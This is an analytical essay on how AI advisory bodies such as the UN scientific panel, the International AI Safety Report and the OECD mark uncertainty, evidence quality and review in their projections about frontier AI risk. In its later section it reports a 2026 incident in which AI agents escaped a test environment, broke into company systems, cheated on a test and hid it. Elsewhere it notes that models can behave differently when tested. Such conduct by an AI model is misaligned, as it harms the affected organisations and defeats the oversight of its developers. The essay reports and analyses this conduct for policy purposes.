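# How Advisory Bodies Should Label and Communicate Uncertain Projections About Frontier AI Risk

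## What advisory bodies are asked to say about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. The frontier moves with each release, so a model at the frontier in January can be well behind it by December. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, answering scientific questions or producing images, whereas older AI systems usually did one job each. An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out using tools, such as a web browser, with little human oversight.

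Governments get much of their advice about frontier AI from advisory bodies, which are groups of experts that assess evidence for decision-makers but do not decide or regulate. These experts report what people have seen AI systems do, draw conclusions from it, project current trends forward, and describe events that may never happen. An official who mistakes one kind of statement for another may spend money on the wrong danger or ignore a real one.

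### The bodies and their mandates

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write one report a year synthesising existing research. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Members may also write thematic briefs when they see a need. The panel's work does not cover military AI.

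The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the writers have full discretion over the text. The second edition, from February 2026, narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and makes no policy recommendations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

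The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, wrote an influential set of AI principles and tracks how governments apply them. It also maintains a database of AI incidents, and it supplied the second Safety Report with four scenarios of AI progress to 2030.

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, which study advanced models and encourage safe practice. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) counted ten countries and the EU that had committed to founding one. They expected the institutes to have close ties to AI companies, and noted that a government institute remains subject to domestic politics.

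The EU's scientific panel is the advisory body closest to a regulator. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026 to advise its AI Office on enforcing the AI Act. By simple majority, they can issue a "qualified alert" about a model they suspect of posing a concrete risk at EU level. An alert lets the Commission demand documents from the model's developer and evaluate the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. A poorly chosen word in an alert could therefore have legal consequences that it would not have in a yearly report.

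The bodies share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and appears on the European Commission's list of EU panel members. When two of these bodies agree, their findings are therefore not fully independent.

### The evidence dilemma

These advisory bodies all face what has come to be called the evidence dilemma: acting early risks poor policy, while waiting for firm evidence risks acting too late. Bengio and colleagues give both risks equal weight, writing that early action can entrench measures that do not work and that delay can leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) emphasizes the risk of delay in its preliminary report, warning that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late to decide. Taken alone, that warning reads as a case for acting soon. Considering both risks leaves the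 question open, and the answer probably differs from measure to measure. A government would want better evidence for banning a class of models than for requiring incident reports, because a ban is harder to reverse if the danger turns out to be small.

Advisers can tell the official how good the evidence is, though this does not resolve the dilemma. Much of the evidence on frontier AI, including company disclosures and early test results, is preliminary, meaning that it has not yet passed peer review, replication or outside checking.

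Frontier AI is changing quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need, doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows threefold to eightfold in the year between annual reports. Every report also has a cut-off date after which its writers considered no new evidence. For the 2026 Safety Report, that date was in December 2025, two months before publication. A rapid assessment, issued in days or weeks with less review than a body's regular reports, shortens the delay but raises the chance of error. It needs a version record, a public list of its versions showing what changed and why.

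The companies also hold most of the data. In 2025, 91% of notable AI models came from the private sector. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. This can mislead even if nobody lies, because an outsider who receives five test results cannot tell whether the company ran five tests or fifty. Even a complete set of results would leave doubts, because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's scores before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards.

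Many AI researchers post their papers online as preprints before any journal or conference has reviewed them, and some never seek review. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to the speed of the field. Of the 17 works cited in the UN panel's section on measuring AI, ten are listed as preprints and four as journal or conference papers, so excluding preprints would have removed most of the section's sources. One of the ten preprints is the International AI Safety Report, which has its own review process.

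### What peer review checks, and what can stand in for it

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to two or more independent specialists. They ask whether the method can answer the question, whether the data support the conclusion, and whether the authors have dealt with earlier findings. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or sends it back for changes, often after some months. Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment and normally take the raw data on trust, so they catch weak reasoning more often than false data. This weakness is worse with frontier AI, because reviewers outside the company often cannot access the version of the model that the authors tested.

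When there is no time for journal peer review, other people can do parts of the job. Outside specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and country nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then read a consolidated draft. These readers can tell whether the report summarises the research fairly, but their review does not make the research itself any sounder. An advisory body's experts can also vet each source themselves. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, does this with government reports and other papers that no journal has reviewed, and accepts those it finds relevant and credible.

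Checking a company's test result requires access to rerun the test or examine the records. For its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel could draw on an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and on disclosures by the two companies concerned. Where the data are confidential, Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary collect them from companies and remove sensitive details before publication. Readers would then depend on the intermediary's selection instead of the company's, which is an improvement only if the intermediary sees all the data.

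The word "reviewed" on a report's cover could mean any of these. Even if forty experts have read a draft, it may rely on a figure that only one company has seen.

### Five sentences about one risk

AI-assisted cyberattacks are a convenient example for showing how statements about a risk differ, because people can already observe some of these attacks. The observation below comes from Bengio and colleagues. The other four sentences are invented, but the projection uses the doubling time at the fast end of the range the UN panel cites.

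| Kind of statement | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what somebody saw or measured | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. | The organisers' records show a different score. |
| Inference: a conclusion from observations | Criminals who use such agents find usable flaws sooner than criminals who do not. | Police case files show that both groups take equally long. |
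| Projection: what follows if stated assumptions hold | If the length of software task that agents can complete doubles every four months, then in two years they will manage intrusions 64 times as long as today's. | The doubling continues for two years, but intrusions fall well short of 64 times. |
| Forecast: how likely an outcome is, all things considered, by a stated date | There is a 20% chance that by the end of 2027 a government will publicly blame an AI agent for closing a hospital. | Of many forecasts that the same people put at 20%, far more or far fewer than a fifth come true. |
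| Scenario: a coherent account of one possible future, with no claim that it is likely | An agent breaks into a software supplier and locks the patient records of forty hospitals over a weekend. | An engineer shows that one of the steps cannot happen. |

The 77% figure could be correct and the inference from it still wrong, because finding flaws may never have been what held criminals back. The projection is harder to prove wrong. If the doubling slows next year, the projection's "if" condition fails, and officials can no longer learn anything from it about intrusions, even though nobody has refuted it. A slowdown would not excuse the forecasters in the same way, because their "all things considered" forecast already includes that possibility. But one event cannot settle a 20% forecast, since both a hospital closure and a quiet year are compatible with it. Only a run of such forecasts will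 show whether events the forecasters give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

No number of years without such an event would disprove the scenario. It can still be useful, particularly as a reasonable worst case, meaning a severe but plausible scenario that planners prepare for without expecting it. For example, a hospital manager can properly use it to test the backups against the weekend it describes without believing that it will happen.

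### Likelihood and confidence

A forecast includes a likelihood, stated in numbers or in words tied to numbers, which is the probability that a statement is true or an event will occur. Confidence is a separate judgement of how good the supporting evidence is.

The likelihood of an event is separate from the confidence in that estimate. An expert might say there is an 85% chance that at least one criminal group will use an AI agent next year to find a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. If the expert relies mainly on AI companies' analyses of how people misuse their products, which outsiders cannot easily check, confidence in that high estimate is low. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second has about a one in ten quintillion chance of guessing a random 128-bit encryption key next year. Confidence in that tiny likelihood is very high because it comes from dividing the number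 of tries by the number of possible keys, 2¹²⁸, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

One careful independent study could lower the 85% estimate to 50%, whereas almost nothing would change the estimate for the key. An official who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably won't happen" will think the first outcome is unlikely, even though its estimated probability is 85%.

### Speed, rigour and inclusiveness

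How well a body can do any of this depends partly on how its members work. In July 2024 the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on who should assess AI's risks. Pouget and colleagues wrote up the workshop's ideas and concluded that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once.

Pouget and colleagues draw their main comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so the findings pass readily into national policy. The process takes five to seven years, and in five years even a quantity that doubles only every seven months grows about 380-fold. Governments may also weaken what the scientists wrote, and Pouget and colleagues see a particular danger of this where the text assigns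 likelihoods to future scenarios. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

Rigour also conflicts with speed. The most current information is held by the companies, so a body that insists on peer-reviewed work excludes it. If the body accepts company data, it has to vet that data, which takes time and skilled people. The UN's committee on atomic radiation uses a lighter procedure, in which governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries.

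They therefore proposed two reports. Governments would help write a broad and slow one at the UN, and independent scientists would write a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year. The scientists could also produce forecasts and scenarios, which governments might politicise.

The General Assembly set up its AI panel so that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments appointed the panel's members through the General Assembly and can question the co-chairs there up to twice a year, but they do not edit the text. This lets the panel work quickly, and it published in July 2026 after first meeting in March. But it may also have less of the political backing that line-by-line approval brings. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global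 Governance* that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility.

Events have partly followed the workshop's plan for forecasts. The scientist-led Safety Report added capability forecasts and the OECD's scenarios in its 2026 edition, while the UN panel's September brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Government editing cannot explain this omission, since governments had no role in producing the text.

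## How the regular AI assessments mark uncertainty

Two series of reports assess frontier AI at regular intervals. The International AI Safety Report has appeared since 2024, and the UN panel published its first report in July 2026. Neither series sets out a fixed scale for likelihood or confidence. They mark uncertainty in other ways, such as a late note from the chair, an asterisk on company research, a list of open questions, or the choice of "could" over "will". Some of these work well, but others fail when someone shortens the text.

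### Results that arrive after the text has closed

An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024 for a summit of governments in Seoul. In the first full edition, Bengio (2025) describes what the contributors changed afterwards. They added subjects such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and rearranged the text to highlight gaps in the evidence. Bengio mentions no reversed judgements in his foreword, so readers would have to compare the two versions to find out whether there were any.

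The contributors stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the edition appeared in January, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a chair's note ahead of the key findings. He reported that o3 had done much better than earlier models on several of the field's hardest tests, including an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself among them, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or speed up. He also wrote that there was no public information about how o3 performed on real work, and that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

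The note separates the observation, the inference and the unknowns, and Bengio admits in it that he was surprised. But it leaves readers to work out how the report's conclusions should change. Bengio lists cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use as subjects the results could bear on, yet the chapters on those subjects stayed the same. An official who wanted to know whether the biology chapter still held would have found no answer. Bengio probably could not have given one, because he had a few weeks at most and only OpenAI's own scores to go on.

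Two shorter Key Updates followed in October and November 2025, so readers did not have to wait more than a year for an update. But in the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe what is new since the previous full edition in January 2025. Readers of the Key Updates would have to work out for themselves what had changed since November.

### Reviewers, dates and asterisks

After the outside reviews described earlier, the writers took up comments on the 2026 edition "where appropriate", but the finished text does not show which comments led to changes. The reviewers included 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies know their own systems best and can catch mistakes others would miss, but they also have an interest in how the report describes those systems. The country nominees gave only technical feedback. According to a disclaimer, the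 text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor, although the chair bears ultimate responsibility for it.

The evidence cut-off is the start of December 2025, with small exceptions. Bengio and colleagues cite a technical paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which its developers posted in December, and an OECD paper dated 2026. The OECD paper matters more because it supplies the four scenarios of AI progress and has an earlier cut-off, October 2025. Someone reading the edition in February therefore saw scenarios that were four months old in a chapter whose other evidence was two months old.

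An asterisk marks the "industry-affiliated references" among the edition's more than 1,400. The list opens by defining these as papers published by a for-profit AI company, or papers with more than half of their authors affiliated with one. The asterisk also appears with the reference number in the text, so readers see it beside the claim. For example, the edition states that most evidence on new reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and all three references for that sentence have an asterisk.

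The asterisk is easy to apply and useful, but it covers less than a reader might assume. It shows who wrote a paper but doesn't show whether anyone checked it. A university study of data that a company chose to share gets no asterisk, and neither does an independently published paper with exactly half its authors in industry.

The writers have also applied the rule unevenly. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, though nearly all its authors worked at Google. Two influential papers from 2022 also lack one, Google researchers' paper on prompting models to reason step by step and OpenAI's on training models with human feedback. All three appear in the list as conference papers, so whoever added the asterisks may have checked the publisher and overlooked the authors.

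The sections on evidence gaps are more useful to a decision-maker. The chapter on capabilities to 2030 lists three gaps: researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will have a given capability, they know little about real-world limits such as energy and chip supply, and they have hardly any data on how far AI speeds up its own development. The chapter adds that even predictable test scores would not resolve the uncertainty, because of the evaluation gap. It also suggests what to watch, including tests on real-world tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation. A research funder can use this list to decide where to spend money. But the gaps are not ranked, so an official cannot tell which of them, once filled, would most change the overall assessment.

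### What "likely" means in the 2026 edition

The glossary of the 2026 edition has no entry for likelihood, confidence, forecast or scenario, and the introduction sets out no scale. Without one, Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for different kinds of claim. They write that AI adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is likely below 10%, which is an estimate of a current figure. They also write that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which is an inference about a company secret, and that AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is a forecast with no date. Readers cannot tell whether "likely" means the same probability in all three cases.

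According to the passages on biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices. This phrase describes the limits of the tests and is compatible with a probability of 1% or 60%, but a hurried reader may take it as a finding that the models do help.

The assessment partly makes up for the missing scale by describing the kind of evidence available. It reports robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it describes the evidence as modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. These descriptions give a rough indication of confidence for whole classes of risk, but not for single findings. The risk chapter also opens with a warning that including a risk does not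 imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action, but readers who go straight to the section on cyberattacks could easily miss it.

Some qualifiers in the body of the edition are missing from its summaries. In its opening list of developments, the edition says that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The chapter on capabilities explains that this figure refers to a success rate of about 80%, which most people would not call reliable. The edition also judges that this rate probably falls short of what many professional settings need before they let a system work alone.

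The figures for computing power show a similar slip. In the box that opens the same chapter, "forecasts suggest" that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. The next page extends a trend of fivefold growth a year to 2030 and gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold. The two figures probably cover different periods, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, but the chapter does not explain the difference. The first figure is also an estimate of what is feasible rather than a forecast in the strict sense, because companies might choose to spend less.

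The summary box also projects that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. It omits the estimate that past data suggest, which is about threefold. That estimate appears only later, with the explanation that two to six is the range researchers cannot exclude.

### Four scenarios without probabilities

For the longer term, the 2026 edition uses scenarios from the OECD. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built four scenarios from published research, expert interviews, strategic foresight exercises and extrapolated trends. They scored each on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, using a scale on which 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Bengio and colleagues reprint shortened versions of the scenarios and add a historical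 comparison to each.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What would bring it about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Larger training runs bring diminishing returns, investment drops, or no major breakthrough arrives | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
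| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Current methods still yield gains, but reasoning skills transfer poorly to new fields and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional digital tasks that might take people a month, under high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome some present weaknesses | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
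| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, though mostly not in physical ones | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

None of the four comes with a probability. Hobbs and colleagues call all of them plausible, by which they mean that the evidence is too weak to discount any. The label could therefore apply to an outcome with a 3% chance or one with a 60% chance.

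They say they left out probabilities because AI's future is uncertain. This is a weak reason on its own, since a probability expresses uncertainty, and forecasters routinely give numbers for events they know little about. A better reason is that, as they explain later, the scenarios do not cover every possible future and could follow one another. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Nobody can sensibly divide 100% among four scenarios that overlap and omit some futures. They could have redrawn the scenarios with sharp boundaries, such as the length of task a system completes in 2030, and then asked for probabilities.

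To judge plausibility, the OECD team interviewed nine technical experts and put the draft scenarios before its Expert Group on AI Futures. The interviewers asked eight questions, including what peak performance the experts expected by 2030 and what evidence there was for or against it. They did not ask how probable any scenario was. The experts had low confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely, but the performance they expected matched the two middle scenarios, "slows" and "continues". Some also considered the acceleration scenario plausible, and some considered a halt plausible.

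The Safety Report omits the OECD paper's finding that the consulted experts leaned towards the middle scenarios. It presents the four scenarios side by side as "all plausible" and notes that experts do not agree on which trajectory is most likely. A reader who sees four boxes of about equal size may well give each a quarter of the probability. One sentence about the experts' expectations would have prevented this without giving any numbers.

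The two documents also draw on many of the same people. Of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, six were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report and a seventh was Bengio. The OECD paper therefore cannot serve as a second opinion on the Safety Report's projections.

The labels on the paper also changed. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* calls its scenarios "plausible but uncertain futures", intended to inform discussion and not to predict. It is a working paper, which the OECD describes as preliminary results or research in progress, and a notice inside says it should not be reported as the organisation's official view. In the Safety Report, it appears under the heading "OECD progress scenarios". The OECD's web page for the paper credits it with contributing "empirical foresight" to the Safety Report.

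### Forecasts a few pages away

The same chapter of the Safety Report contains forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts and experienced forecasters. Unlike the scenarios, these forecasts give specific numbers, so later results can show that they were badly wrong. For FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems written to be hard for AI, the experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would solve 75% by 2030. The forecast is easy to misread because it uses percentages for both the models' score and the chance of reaching it. When Bengio and colleagues published it, the best score they cited for the whole set was about 25%. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting 88%, which is above the midpoint of the forecasts for 2030.

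The experts expected deployment of self-driving vehicles still to be limited in 2030, held back by regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance. The institute also asked how much electricity AI would use, and the median answer was that training and running AI systems would take up 7.4% of US consumption by the end of 2030. The Safety Report gives no range around the electricity figure, so an energy planner cannot tell whether the experts nearly all said 7% or split between 3% and 15%, which would call for different preparations.

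In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, equal to those from 2018 to 2024, into two years. This is close to the OECD's acceleration scenario. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The figure rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Bengio and colleagues do not specify whose estimate rose, but it was presumably the superforecasters', since the specialists had started at 20%.

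This is the closest the chapter comes to giving a probability for the fourth scenario, but it does not connect the two. Connecting them would have required some care, because faster research is one route to human-level systems but could occur without producing them by 2030. Still, an official who learns that two groups of forecasters put a similar development at 8% and 20% knows more than one who learns only that it is plausible. The gap is also useful because it shows how much the estimate depends on which group is asked.

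### The UN panel's Preliminary Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called its July 2026 report preliminary because it is the first instalment of the panel's work. The label does not grade the evidence, some of which is solid. In the disclaimer, the panel explains that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member need endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

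A disclaimer of this kind is honest, and with 40 authors from 37 countries it may be the only kind possible. But it applies equally to the whole document. If three members rejected a sentence on loss of control and all 40 accepted one on language coverage, both would look the same. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, so it could mark the disputed passages.

The panel also writes that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", and it promised updates during the year through thematic briefs. In its press release, the United Nations also promised regular assessments as AI evolves. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel has not explained how readers will learn that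 a particular finding has changed. It also gives no cut-off date for the evidence in the July report, saying only that the report reflects the best evidence at the time of publication. The report's first chart has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May.

Near the end, the panel lists examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
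- the shape of AI's effects on the labour market
- how far AI helps non-state groups make biological or chemical weapons
- AI's full use of energy, water and minerals, for lack of standard measurements
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws, codes and other governance instruments work in practice
- the long-term effects on individuals, culture and society

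The list is better than a general admission of uncertainty because its entries identify the kind of ignorance involved. Productivity forecasts, for instance, differ because economists make different assumptions about adoption and about new kinds of work. On biological weapons, the panel accepts that AI is lowering the expertise needed but considers the extent of the danger poorly understood. The list omits loss of control, although much of the evidence the panel cites for it comes from laboratory settings. The panel offers the list only as examples, so the omission doesn't show that the panel is confident about loss of control.

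The list also fits poorly with some earlier passages. The panel reports that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It calls this difference evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The difference may also arise because the American figure covers workers aged 22 to 25, while the Danish one is not limited to that group. Twenty-seven pages later, the panel states that research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. That statement is safer, but a reader who stopped early would miss it.

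A chart caption mixes an observation with a projection. The panel writes that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has already grown about fivefold since 2023, but this compares about $150 billion in that year with a projected $770 billion for the whole of 2026. The chart shows spending at an annual rate of about $650 billion in the first quarter, a little over four times the 2023 level, so the rest of the increase had not yet happened.

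### From "certain software tasks" to "task complexity"

One sentence in the panel's summary drew on work by METR, an independent evaluation group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The panel wrote that, in one study, the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can accomplish had been doubling every four to seven months. Reuters then reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling at that rate. The table compares these two versions with the fuller account in the Safety Report and a caption from the UN report itself.

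| Where it appears | What is doubling | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, chapter on capabilities | The length of well-specified software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete 80% of the time | |
| UN panel, summary | The length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can accomplish | The success rate |
| UN panel, chart caption | The "complexity" of software engineering and research tasks, gauged by human working time | The success rate, and length as the thing measured |
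| Reuters | AI's "task complexity" | The success rate, length, and the restriction to software |

Dropping the word "software" changes the claim most. A health minister who reads that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every few months may expect the same in diagnosis or hospital planning. Bengio and colleagues write that projections for other fields are scarce, and that nobody knows how well the gains will transfer to areas with less training data. Even within software, the test tasks leave out much of what makes real projects hard, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

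A task's length is also different from its complexity. Checking two thousand invoices is simple work that takes a person days, while spotting the flaw in a short proof may take an expert ten minutes and be impossible for everyone else. Doubling a task's length has a clear meaning, such as going from one hour to two, but it is hard to say what doubling its complexity would mean.

Reuters is only partly to blame, because the panel used "complexity" in its own caption and a journalist could have copied the word in good faith. The panel's summary had also already left out the success rate, which greatly affects how long a task the systems can manage. According to the Safety Report, the best systems in 2025 managed tasks of about two and a half hours at a 50% success rate, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

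The phrase "four to seven months" could also mislead, because most readers will take it as a margin of error around one rate. The panel's chart shows two rates, a doubling every 6.6 months over the longer run and every 4.6 months since October 2024. The range probably comes from those two periods. If so, the panel has presented a reported acceleration as uncertainty. It could have written "about every seven months until late 2024, and about every five since", which is hardly any longer.

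The UN itself also strengthened the panel's message. The panel writes in the report that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" with AI, but the central warning on the report's web page is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace". The change turns a description of the present into something close to a claim that they will never keep up.

### How independent the panel is

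Secretary-General António Guterres presented the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "fully independent" at the launch (transcript of the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Parts of the panel's report give sceptics grounds to question that description. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for transboundary risks of this scale, and both documents it cites in support come from the UN. It describes a UN-based platform for talks between governments, scientists and AI companies as a promising option, and suggests that a global AI fund, which Guterres had proposed, may help countries that cannot pay for their own AI development. These are views about which institutions should have a role and money, and they come from a panel that the UN created and whose mandate excludes prescribing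 policy.

According to the panel's disclaimer, its members had full discretion over the content, and the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. The panel also presents the UN platform as a complement to existing summits and standards bodies. This answers the suspicion that officials dictated the text, but not the milder objection that experts chosen by the UN may view it favorably. The panel could easily meet that objection by marking passages about the UN's role as its opinion, separate from its findings.

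A separate question is how independent the UN panel is of other assessments. Five of its 40 members, including Bengio, had also worked on the 2025 Safety Report as chair, writer, adviser or national nominee. The panel cites the 2026 Safety Report often and lists it twice in its references, as numbers 10 and 21. The UN report cites number 21 for the evidence dilemma, so its source on that point is the group that Bengio chairs.

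## Rapid publications on AI incidents and new models

In July 2026, an incident came to light a fortnight after the UN panel published its annual report. The next annual report is not due until May 2027, so the panel wrote its first thematic brief. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly reports on single tests, and the EU's scientific panel can issue qualified alerts. Experts who write this quickly have less time to check their evidence, so their readers depend more on the labels.

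### The brief and its timetable

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the agents were cheating on a test and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

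OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and a fuller account followed on 26 August. The panel published its brief on 21 September, 62 days after the disclosure but only 26 days after the fuller account. World leaders were then arriving in New York for the General Assembly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council that week, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Waiting a few more weeks would have allowed more checking, but the brief would have come out after the leaders had left. Health advisers faced a similar choice with early findings on virus variants.

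In the brief, the panel describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, but it makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to decision-makers. It also gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel adds that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. This addition is useful because readers who find no probability may assume that it is low.

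Leaving out a probability is defensible. To estimate a rate from one incident, the panel would need to know how many similar tests ended without an incident, and it acknowledges that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. But it could have forecast something narrower that everyone could check by the next annual report, such as the chance that another developer will disclose a break-in by its own agents before May 2027.

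### What "advance unedited" leaves out

The panel calls the text an "advance unedited version". The UN normally uses this label for a document it releases before its editors have finished with the language and layout. Readers can't tell from the label whether any scientist outside the panel has checked the argument. Someone used to academic preprints may take it as a warning that the findings are provisional, while a diplomat who sees it often may take it as a formality.

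Neither the press release nor the panel's web page for the brief describes a scientific review. The United Nations says the panel may consult outside experts informally, but neither document names any it consulted. The UN does not review or approve the findings, so the panel's members presumably did most of the checking themselves. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke writes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. He also points out that the General Assembly never set the panel's working methods, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write them.

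By contrast, the International AI Safety Report goes through several groups of outside readers and names many of them. The panel could hardly have done the same in 26 days, but it could have stated in one sentence how many members had approved the text and whether any outside specialist had read it. On the day the brief came out, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Their feedback could serve as a kind of review after publication if the panel publishes it or revises the text in response.

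The version number is a better label. The file is marked as version 1 and dated 21 September, and the panel promises to post updates at the same address with earlier versions listed below, so a reader who cited the first version will be able to find it again. The panel does not promise to explain what it changed or why, which someone who had already acted on the old text would need to know. So far, the page lists only version 1, perhaps because nobody has found a mistake or because the editing is unfinished. The page also gives the brief two slightly different titles, an error an editor would catch.

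### Sources and interests

The panel names OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR as its main sources. The two companies have different interests, because the agents were OpenAI's and Hugging Face was a victim, so a fact they agree on is more credible than a claim from only one of them. METR is outside both companies. Using these sources partly answers an objection to the panel's July report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel warned against developers' assessments of their own systems, yet relied heavily on such evidence without explaining how it corrected for this.

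Readers would still benefit from knowing which source supports which finding. For example, dpa-AFX, citing the brief, reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These numbers presumably come from OpenAI's logs. They are much more reliable if METR did the counting itself than if OpenAI supplied the totals.

The panel's interests are also relevant. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies. Tucker and colleagues add that the July report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much they gave or include declarations of members' interests. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed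 AI companies it assessed.

These ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief is unfavorable to OpenAI. But an employee of a rival company could have an interest in making OpenAI look worse. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and for a paper about two companies, the public version could be a short list of authors who have worked for, invested in or taken money from either company or a direct competitor.

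### Observed conduct and inferred goals

The panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. This stops readers from mistaking a projection for a finding, but the account of the incident still mixes observation with inference.

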